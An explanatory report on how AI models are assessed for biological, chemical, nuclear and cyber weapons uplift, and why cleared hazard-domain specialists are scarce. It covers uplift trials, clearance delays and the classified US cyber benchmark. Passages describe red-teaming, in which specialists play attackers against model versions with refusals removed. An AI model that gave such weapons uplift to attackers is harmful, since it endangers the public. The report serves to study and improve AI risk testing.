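# The shortage of security-cleared and hazard-domain specialists for AI risk assessment

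## What are hazard assessments and security clearances?

A hazard assessment is a judgement of how much an AI model would help someone cause harm in a hazard domain, a field whose knowledge can enable mass harm. The hazard domains are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and offensive cyber operations. AI companies assess their own models before release, and governments also assess some of them. In the US, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, does this under voluntary agreements with the companies. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All these assessors need people with first-hand knowledge of the hazard domains. Few people have that knowledge, governments already employ many of them, and some of what they know is secret or restricted by law.

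The result of a hazard assessment can determine who gets to use a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes AI companies' published safety policies as nested if-then commitments, in which a company applies a safeguard it chose in advance if a model crosses a set capability threshold. The company might limit the model to verified users at a low threshold, or withhold it from the public at a high one. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities. Nearly all the published policies include such thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

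### From threat to verdict

An assessment starts with a description of the threat. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), advised developers to write down who might misuse a model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. This takes both scientists, who can tell which steps usually defeat an amateur, and analysts who have studied real attackers and can tell who might try. The guidance also noted that government agencies hold sensitive information about threat actors and past incidents, so the work involves secrecy from the start.

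The choice of threat also determines how rare the experts needed later will be. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic considered two chemical and biological threats. One is a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known weapon. The other is a well-funded team that wants to make a new weapon and, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. To test for the second threat, a company must find people who can recognise help at the level of those specialists.

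Experts also write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can put to any model and usually mark by itself. In biology, the informative questions test tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down, so the writers need laboratory experience. In cyber, security engineers build practice systems with a planted weakness and test whether the model can find and exploit it. The experts do this work once and the benchmark can then be run on every later model, so this is the most efficient use of their time.

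These tests become less useful as models improve, though. According to Anthropic, human experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a virology test from the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The test does not measure what an untrained person could do with the model's help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended starting with cheap automated tests and using more expensive methods if the results are inconclusive or worrying.

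One of the more expensive methods is red-teaming. A specialist plays the attacker in a long conversation with the model, follows up on its answers and looks for dangerous help that no prewritten question covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes red-teaming from a benchmark by this back-and-forth between the person and the model. Companies often supply a version of the model without the usual refusals, so that the test measures what the model knows. The tester has to be a specialist because models can sound fluent even when they are wrong. Anthropic's reviewers found errors of an order of magnitude and figures that proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans.

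An uplift trial measures uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other available tools would give. The direct way to do this is to give some people the model and others only a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of this kind, run for Amazon with the firm Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 took part. The nuclear trial had no minimum qualification, while the other three required at least one relevant college course but no finished degree in the field. Participants wrote attack plans but did not carry them out. Some used web search alone, some used the model, and another group planned without the model and then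 revised their plans with it on a second day.

Participants in an uplift trial are mostly amateurs by design, and recruiters can find hundreds of them. The people who set up the exercise and mark the results are scarce. Gupta and colleagues used 67 graders. The technical graders had or nearly had a doctorate in the domain, had specific weapons expertise, or, for the radiological and nuclear plans, had spent decades in technical jobs at reactors. The operational graders, who judged whether the attacker could avoid the police and carry out the plan, were scholars of terrorism or organised crime, or people with typically ten or more years in military, intelligence or law enforcement work. The listed qualifications did not include a security clearance.

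Each plan was graded four to six times by people who did not know whether the model had helped. Based on the group sizes, there were about 700 plans, so at least 2,800 gradings. The radiological and nuclear graders had the heaviest load. The study lists eleven technical graders for each of these two domains, but they were largely the same people. If they were exactly the same eleven, each marked about 60 plans, roughly twice as many as a chemist or biologist.

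Small panels also make disagreement between experts hard to interpret. Anthropic asked its reviewers to score uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With only three reviewers, it is impossible to tell whether the 0 reflects a different scenario, an unusually poor session with the model or a flaw that the other two missed.

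The last step is the verdict, and Gupta and colleagues set their rule for it in advance. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, was at least a tenth of the scoring range, and held both for plans people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans they revised with it. Only the radiological domain met that rule. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem and updated its content filters, and the model fell below the thresholds when the test was repeated.

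Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 involved more judgement. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model crossed the lower threshold, so it applied the safeguards as though it had. It decided that the model did not cross the higher one, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique from the same month, that second decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts. The critique still agrees with Anthropic, but so few experts would be an uncomfortably small base for a judgement about catastrophic weapons. The U.S. AI Safety Institute thought expert groups were most valuable when they combined scientific and security expertise, and that combination is most common among people who have worked for governments.

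### How US clearances work

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may be given classified information up to a stated level. The United States has three general levels, which the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) defines by the damage a leak would do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

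Some classified information requires special access in addition to a clearance. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods, and Special Access Programs cover highly sensitive projects. Neither is a clearance level above Top Secret. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, explains that a person with a Top Secret clearance cannot see anything in a compartment until the people who control it have "read" that person "into" it, and that the work then happens inside secure facilities. These are usually called SCIFs, or sensitive compartmented information facilities. This is a practical problem for AI testing, because a tester who wants to type a classified question needs a copy of the model on an approved computer system, and the company's ordinary service is not one.

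Under the Atomic Energy Act, US nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A physicist with no government job can therefore create classified information without ever having seen any. The Department of Energy, which owns the US weapons laboratories, grants the Q clearance for access to the most sensitive Restricted Data and the L clearance for less sensitive material. The background investigations for Q and L are roughly as deep as those for Top Secret and Secret, respectively.

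None of these clearances gives access to every file at its level. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning their duties require that particular information. For example, an expert on one country's chemical weapons programme cannot see the files on another's unless their work requires it.

Nor can anyone simply apply. The Congressional Research Service is plain on this point: only a sponsoring federal agency can start the process, and it does so for a specific position that needs the access. A retired virologist who would like to help test AI models has to find a sponsor first, and then wait, often for months. Generally only US citizens qualify, although an agency may grant limited access to a non-citizen with special expertise if it can investigate the previous ten years of that person's life. People outside government usually come in through a contractor. The contractor needs a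 facility clearance, a government's decision that an organisation may hold classified contracts and sponsor its staff for clearances, and each employee who will see classified material needs a personal clearance as well. An AI company without classified contracts thus has no route of its own to a cleared biologist except to hire one whose clearance another body sponsors. (Britain runs a separate system, in which developed vetting is the level for regular access to top secret material.)

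### Controls short of classification

Much of the sensitive knowledge in the hazard domains is not classified at all. Other rules cover it, and they let in different people.

| Kind of control | What it covers | What a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Secrets whose release would damage national security | A clearance at the right level and a need-to-know |
| Controlled unclassified information | Unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as security details of nuclear sites | A lawful government purpose; no clearance |
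| Export-controlled technical data | Know-how for military items and for some civilian technology with military uses, including a private firm's own designs | US citizenship, permanent residence or protected status such as asylum; for others, a licence where the rules require one |
| Select agent access | Physical access to listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants | A place at a registered laboratory and approval after an FBI records check, the security risk assessment |

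A permanent resident of the United States can read export-controlled drawings without a licence but generally cannot get a clearance. A visiting researcher from abroad can pass the security risk assessment and handle a dangerous bacterium. The laboratory may still need a licence to show that researcher certain technical data, because releasing it to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A cleared intelligence analyst may have read secret reports on biological weapons for years but have no right to enter the laboratory.

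Select agent approval differs from the others because it controls access to a material but does not restrict most knowledge about it. Anyone can read published papers on a listed pathogen. The approval does identify, imperfectly, a group of people permitted to do hands-on work, which is how people gain tacit knowledge. Many of them will never have needed a clearance.

### Counting usable specialists

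How many people can do a hazard assessment that needs a clearance? The answer is a chain of shares:

*usable specialists = people with the domain skill × share eligible by nationality × share cleared × share free to take the work × share able to test AI models*

"Cleared" means holding a current clearance at the level the work needs. "Free" means having time for the work and being allowed to do it under the person's employer, contract and conflict-of-interest rules. The last share is included because someone can know a pathogen or a weapon well without knowing how to elicit a model's capabilities or tell a lucky answer from a reliable one.

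Each share is conditional on the ones before it. The share cleared is measured among people with the skill and the right nationality, and the share free among those who are also cleared. Multiplying such shares gives an exact result, but multiplying figures from separate surveys can give a badly wrong one because the traits are correlated. People learn nuclear weapons design almost entirely in cleared jobs, so a far higher share of them are cleared than of physicists in general. Cleared people are also less likely to be free, since they usually hold a clearance because a government or contractor already has them working on something. The share with AI skills is probably lower among cleared people too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* places most US expertise in AI security outside the federal government, in industry, universities and research organisations,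 so a rate measured there would overstate AI skill in the cleared workforce.

The estimate can also count nationality twice. US clearances go almost only to citizens, so a published figure for the share of a whole profession that holds clearances already reflects the nationality filter, and multiplying it by the share of citizens would apply that filter again. Citizenship and clearance are separate factors in the chain because they have different remedies. An agency can clear more citizens by working through its backlog faster, but that would not make a foreign expert a citizen. If a test needs no clearance, the cleared share drops out of the chain, but a nationality rule can still apply. CAISSI, for example, requires all its employees to be US citizens.

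Separate sources can still set an upper limit on the number of usable specialists, because that number cannot exceed the size of any group that must include them all. For example, a firm count of the cleared people in one domain limits the number of usable specialists there, even if nobody has measured how many of those people are available.

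## Which AI tests need people with clearances?

An AI test needs people with clearances if the correct answers are secret, if it relies on secret intelligence about attackers, or if the government has classified the test itself. Many hazard assessments meet none of these conditions. The qualifications listed for Amazon's 67 graders, for example, did not include a clearance. Most demand for cleared specialists comes from government testing, and in 2026 the US government made more of that testing secret.

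### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the US signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They had to consult several White House offices and NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

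A model that meets a set threshold on this benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no definition of the threshold, so a developer cannot work out from the text whether a model qualifies. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, that "determination" is only the choice of threshold, and the order names nobody to rule on individual models. In practice most readers give the NSA director both powers, including Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and a guide to the agencies involved, Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

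The next steps are voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. This first, limited release may come well before a public one. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

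A security clearance often takes months, so an agency can use the thirty-day window only if it has a standing team of people who are already cleared.

A White House official said the government finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details when the White House called them in for a briefing. Later that month, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but Defense One noted that this did not establish that companies had begun handing over unreleased ones. The White House had also told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Agencies can still test these models after release, but by then attackers can download them too.

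"Access" might mean that NSA staff use a model through the company's own service, which rules out classified questions, or that the agency runs a copy inside a government system. Access through the company is also less dependable for the government. Parts of NSA temporarily lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls.

The number of testers this work requires is unknown. The order gives no staffing figure and relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the resources for building the benchmark among the matters the order leaves unclear. The three lead bodies also differ widely in staffing and experience. Horizon, which places technical specialists in government, describes NSA's pool of cyber talent as one of the deepest in government. By June 2026, CISA had lost about a third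 of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before this year. NSA's cleared cyber staff will therefore probably do much of the technical work.

### Objections to a secret threshold

Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no role for outside experts who could catch a mistake. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer's model can be labeled even if the developer declines to hand it over, and that the developer cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label.

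The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn their own scores but points out that staff without clearances may not see them. If so, the order creates demand for cleared people inside AI companies as well as in government, because a company needs an engineer who is allowed to read a result in order to understand or dispute it.

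Hickok accepts that there is good reason for the secrecy, because a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the US government can and cannot detect. Liu proposes keeping the benchmark classified and having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cyber projects. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

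This would provide a second opinion, but the assessors would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. The change also would not add any specialists. These centres already work for the agencies that are building the benchmark, so unless they hire, their cleared staff would have to drop other work. Liu acknowledges that another layer takes time and resources but thinks the existing contracts and staff make the extra work manageable. That may be right for a few models a year, but it seems less likely if every major release needs two cleared teams within 30 days.

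### CAISSI's smaller public role

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites two: a September 2025 study that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone could read these without a clearance, and outside researchers could compare the findings with their own.

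The centre's role seemed to be growing in May 2026. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that developers supplied versions with reduced safeguards and that the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. But Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that month that spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, were already at odds over who should evaluate models.

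For cyber testing, the executive order largely favoured the NSA, since NIST has only a consulting role. A week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the testing centre. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to allow publication where possible. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirmed the halt in November.

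The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI; "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). It is still responsible for assessing new models, including their cyber and biological capabilities. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

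An unpublished result may be unclassified, and CAISSI can still discuss its findings with developers. Its partners can also publish. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI released in October. But an unpublished evaluation affects outside experts in much the same way as a classified one. A university virologist cannot check the government's reasoning or build on its methods, so people inside the government have to do the checking.

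### TRAINS and the specialists CAISSI can borrow

With $10 million a year, CAISI cannot employ experts in every hazard domain, so it relies on experts from other agencies. It has chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce since November 2024, when it was still the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises in areas including nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, and cyber risks, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

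NIST says only that each member will lend expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. The ordinary work of the founding members gives a fair idea of what each can offer:

| Founding member | What it can offer |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy and ten national laboratories | Nuclear weapons knowledge, wider CBRN expertise, supercomputers and classified facilities |
| Department of Defense, including NSA and the department's AI office | Offensive and defensive cyber skills, signals intelligence, experience of military AI |
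| Department of Homeland Security, including CISA | Knowledge of civilian networks and critical infrastructure |
| National Institutes of Health | Biomedical science |

The Energy Department's contribution is the hardest to replace because its three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have both deep CBRN expertise and facilities where staff can legally run classified tests. Horizon thinks the national laboratories could plausibly take over some of CAISI's work if the centre shrinks. In mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, suggested that the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could do CBRN testing.

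TRAINS makes better use of the specialists the government already has, but the agencies that lend these specialists still need them. A weapons designer who spends a month testing a model loses that month of weapons work. NSPM-11, the executive order's companion memorandum, also provides for a reserve of vetted outside experts, but they specialize in AI rather than in weapons or other hazards.

### What has to be secret

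To identify which tests need people with clearances, it is more useful to sort them by the information they depend on than by the organization that runs them. A national laboratory can run an unclassified chemistry test, and a private company may need secret information to decide which threats matter.

| What the test depends on | Examples | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Classified ground truth, meaning that the correct answers are secret | Checking unpublished details of nuclear weapon design; scoring models on the US government's cyber benchmark | Cleared specialists with a need-to-know, on an approved system |
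| Classified threat intelligence | Deciding which groups are seeking a weapon and what has held them back | Cleared analysts for the threat; open-literature experts for much of the testing |
| Neither | Virology and chemistry questions from published science; uplift trials with novices; attacks on practice computer systems | Open-literature experts |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where the facts needed to check a model's answers are classified. A specialist without a clearance, working from unclassified material, can spot an answer that breaks the laws of physics or contradicts published work, but cannot tell whether a plausible unpublished detail matches a real weapon. Someone with a Q clearance and the right experience can check such details. If a model produced a correct secret detail, the record of the conversation could itself legally be Restricted Data, even if the question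 came from a textbook.

Many nuclear tests, such as Amazon's trial with novices, don't need people with clearances, because public knowledge is enough to tell whether a model makes a novice more capable. A company needs a weapons designer only when it wants to know whether the model offers more than the open literature does.

In biology and chemistry, the secret information is more often about the attacker. Intelligence analysts are the people to ask whether the well-funded teams in Anthropic's higher threshold exist and which skills they lack. Scientists can assess whether the model could stand in for a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic relied on expert reviewers for that question. A company could do all the science well and still test for the wrong attacker, so it would benefit from a cleared analyst's advice when it chooses the threat and again when it interprets the results. The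 reviewers who work between those two stages mostly need laboratory experience.

Cyber tests are the least likely to need secret answers, because a computer can usually record whether a model broke into a practice system. The government has classified its benchmark mainly to hide what it knows, so much of the new demand for cleared cyber testers comes from a policy decision. Some cyber tests still need cleared people, because a practice system may be a poor stand-in for a well-defended military network, and people who know such networks from the inside usually hold clearances. The NSA has been using a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Defense One. An outside security firm would need cleared staff to do that work.

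The executive order therefore does not match the technical need very well. It sets up a classified process for cyber, where open tests work best, and gives no task to the Energy Department, whose nuclear knowledge outsiders cannot replace. The focus on cyber is understandable, since the order followed the alarm over Mythos's cyber abilities. CAISI and TRAINS still cover the other domains, but neither the order nor NIST's account of TRAINS gives the number of government testers, so it cannot be compared with Amazon's 67 graders.

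### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Sometimes a test becomes secret because of what it finds. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

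The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The government made the first announcement on December 2, when NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director added in a joint statement that the disclosures posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

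Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery more explicitly the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, also reported that the NCSC had heard of it from its US partner through classified channels.

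Nothing in the companies' account suggests that their researchers needed clearances to find the weaknesses. Secrecy became important afterwards, when governments had to assess the danger and share the details with an ally. It also shut out many of the people best able to help. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that academic cryptographers have largely been silent about the findings. As far as he understands, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they go public. A promise of secrecy is not a clearance, but either can keep an expert from discussing the problem with colleagues.

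Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. To check those safeguards against the weaknesses already found, testers must know what those weaknesses are. For now, only people given access by the companies or the governments involved can do this, although many other cryptographers have the skill.

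## How long does a US clearance take?

A contractor's employee waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Neither figure includes the time before the person applies, or the extra approvals that many intelligence posts require. Official reports also contain much shorter times, such as 60 or 28 days, but these cover a single stage or a decision that gives no access to classified information.

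### From sponsorship to the first classified file

Suppose a defence contractor wants a chemist without a clearance to work on classified AI tests. The contractor can request a clearance because it has a facility clearance and a contract that requires the chemist to see Top Secret material. The request goes to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of the federal government's background investigations.

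Even this first step can be delayed. For requests made from November 3, 2025, during the government shutdown, DCSA's *NISP Notification* required an official at the agency that had issued the contract to name each applicant and confirm that the person needed the clearance for work that could legally continue.

The chemist then fills in a long online questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, finances and foreign contacts, and gives fingerprints. Investigators send back about 4% of applications because something is missing or the sponsor has asked for the wrong level of investigation. Fixing the problem can take weeks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. (The council is the group of senior officials in charge of reforming the vetting system.)

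Next, investigators check records and interview people who know the chemist. Adjudicators then decide whether anything in the file should disqualify the chemist. On average, a contractor's Top Secret case spends 20 days in initial processing, 97 in investigation and 126 in adjudication.

The long last stage rarely ends in refusal. The head of the Pentagon's hearings office told NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that discusses industrial security, that 98% of applications and reinvestigations succeed. The process therefore rejects few of the specialists who apply, although people who expect to fail may never apply.

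The chemist's wait could be far from the average. According to ClearanceJobs, foreign involvement, money problems, criminal conduct and drug use can all make a case take much longer. Foreign ties are probably the main problem for scientists, since many have overseas co-authors, former students or relatives. A chemist with a long international career may pose little security risk and still need months of extra checking.

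Some intelligence posts also require a polygraph. ClearanceJobs lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons many candidates wait six months to a year, and sometimes longer for a Top Secret clearance.

If the work involves Sensitive Compartmented Information, an agency must also nominate the chemist for access and read them in. Contractors complained to NISPPAC in March 2026 that the military had done nothing for over a year to fix delays in this step. The delays seem fixable, because an Air Force pilot programme had cut processing times by 60–80%. The chemist also needs a secure facility to work in, and contractors reported waiting 12 to 18 months for the government to approve one, although a new pilot programme lets small firms and universities use a provider's approved systems instead.

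### What each clock measures

| Average | Period | Cases counted | Part of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 days | Latest figure, 2026 | All contractor Top Secret cases | Application to decision |
| 227 days | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% of contractor Top Secret cases | Application to decision |
| 205 days | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% of Top Secret cases across the executive branch | Application to decision |
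| 60 days | April–June 2026 | Fastest 90% of DCSA's high-risk cases, including Top Secret | Investigation only |
| 28 days | October–December 2025 | High-risk posts at agencies that report the figure | Permission to start work, without a clearance |

The reported time for contractors' Top Secret cases rose from 227 to 243 days in 2026, but this may not mean that cases slowed. The older figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and the newer one includes them, so ClearanceJobs warns against comparing the two.

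The slowest cases could easily account for the whole difference. If the fastest 90% still averaged 227 days, the slowest 10% would have to average 387 days to bring the overall average to 243 (243 × 10 − 227 × 9 = 387), which is plausible for cases with complications. If the slowest 10% averaged 500 days, the rest would have averaged 214, an improvement on 227. It is impossible to tell from the published averages whether contractors' cases got faster or slower.

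Government-wide averages are lower than those for contractors. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90% of cases across the executive branch averaged 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The contractor averages on the same basis were 227 and 156 days. ClearanceJobs attributes the difference to the large number of military recruits in the government-wide data. Recruits are mostly young, so investigators have fewer past jobs, homes and foreign contacts to check. Most also need only a Secret clearance, which probably explains why the gap is much wider at that level. The contractor figures are therefore a better guide for a mid-career scientist joining a private firm.

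Sources also disagree about when the count starts. The council says its count begins when an agency starts to collect information from the applicant. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which supplies the data, starts counting on the day the applicant submits the form, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The count for contractors also starts at submission. The average therefore leaves out the time an applicant takes to fill in the form, including any weeks spent finding old addresses.

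### Where the backlog went

DCSA cut its backlog of pending investigations by 56% in 2025, to about 117,000, which implies that the year began with around 266,000. The backlog reached a low of 98,000 in January 2026, but had climbed back above 152,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), according to the Performance Accountability Council. This rise reversed about a third of the fall since the start of 2025. DCSA had been aiming for about 80,000 by the end of September.

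Part of the increase came from people who already had clearances. The government now monitors them through continuous record checks instead of reinvestigating them every few years, and some of the resulting alerts need an investigator. The number of these cases pending rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The military and other agencies also sent DCSA more new requests.

Even before that increase, much of the work had simply moved to the next stage. DCSA's slides for NISPPAC give the number of contractor cases waiting at each stage:

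| Contractor cases pending | End of September 2025 | February 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, investigation | 12,300 | 4,900 |
| Top Secret, adjudication | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Secret, investigation | 11,500 | 8,600 |
| Secret, adjudication | 4,200 | 9,100 |

A DCSA adviser told the committee that working through the investigations had sent a massive influx of cases to adjudicators. For Secret clearances, the total number of cases across both stages rose from 15,700 to 17,700.

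A simple formula gives the effect on waiting times when cases leave a stage at a steady rate:

*expected wait at a stage = cases pending ÷ cases finished per day*

If adjudicators decide cases at a constant rate, the wait for a Top Secret adjudication nearly doubles when the queue grows from 1,600 cases to 3,000. At an invented rate of 40 cases a day, for example, it rises from about 40 days to 75. For Secret cases, the wait more than doubles.

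The formula gives a more encouraging result for the Top Secret process as a whole. The number of contractor cases in the two stages combined fell from 13,900 to 7,900, so new applicants should eventually wait less if DCSA keeps finishing cases at the same pace. Published averages are slow to reflect this because they count only finished cases. When DCSA closes a file that has been open for 18 months, the whole 18 months goes into that quarter's average. The Performance Accountability Council gave this as one reason times still looked poor at the end of 2025.

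The stage figures also suggest that the main bottleneck has moved from investigation to adjudication. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025 (July to September), high-risk cases across the government averaged 220 days, of which investigation took 168 and adjudication 40. In the latest contractor figures, adjudication takes longer than investigation. The two sets of figures cover different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but it fits what DCSA told contractors. Hiring more adjudicators would now shorten the wait for a contractor's chemist more than hiring more investigators would.

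### Missed goals and unreliable figures

Agencies have missed nearly all their deadlines for years. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The new goal for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, is an average of 75 days. That average includes the slowest 10% of cases, which the old goal left out.

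The data behind these comparisons are poor. GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics from mid-2024 against agencies' case records and found that 36 were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors occurred because DCSA removed the slowest 10% of cases separately for each stage, when it was supposed to remove them once and use the remaining cases for every average. A case that moved quickly until it spent five months with an adjudicator could therefore be left out of the adjudication average.

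DCSA's faulty method made each stage look faster than it was. At one agency, the first stage averaged 28 days in the official data but 36 when GAO calculated it correctly. DCSA used the method from fiscal 2020 and corrected it for data from fiscal 2025 onwards. Czyz testified that Top Secret times had grown longer between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The correction may explain some of that increase, but it is too small to explain the missed goals.

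The delays also have a technical cause. The Defense Department began building a new IT system for background investigations in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but now aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027. It had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors by the end of fiscal 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The wider vetting reform depends on this system, and officials have postponed the reform's completion from 2026 to 2028.

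Czyz considers the latest cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The programme has not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they slipped, and it has not calculated the risk of missing its dates. Its managers replied that such methods do not suit their practice of planning and building software in short stages. Their reply is less persuasive because the programme has already missed several deadlines. Plans to recruit AI testers are safer if they assume that the new system will not shorten waits before 2028.

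### Q clearances and transfers between agencies

Energy Department contractors, including staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories, seem to get clearances at the Q and Top Secret tier faster than defence contractors do. The department's slides for NISPPAC show that the fastest 90% of initial cases took an average of 153 days in one month of 2025 and 187 days in another. The comparable average for defence contractors was 227 days at the end of the year. One likely reason is that the Energy Department decides its own cases, so they don't enter DCSA's adjudication queue.

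The department reported 9,265 of these decisions in 2025. That figure covers everyone whose job requires the clearance, including guards, technicians and office staff, so it is a poor guide to the number of new weapons experts.

For AI testing, borrowing someone who already has a clearance, as the TRAINS taskforce does, is usually quicker. This depends on reciprocity, one agency's acceptance of a clearance granted by another. Within the Defense Department, DCSA approves such transfers in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The council has no equivalent figure for the rest of the government, so it is unclear how long a weapons designer would wait to move from Los Alamos to a testing team at NSA.

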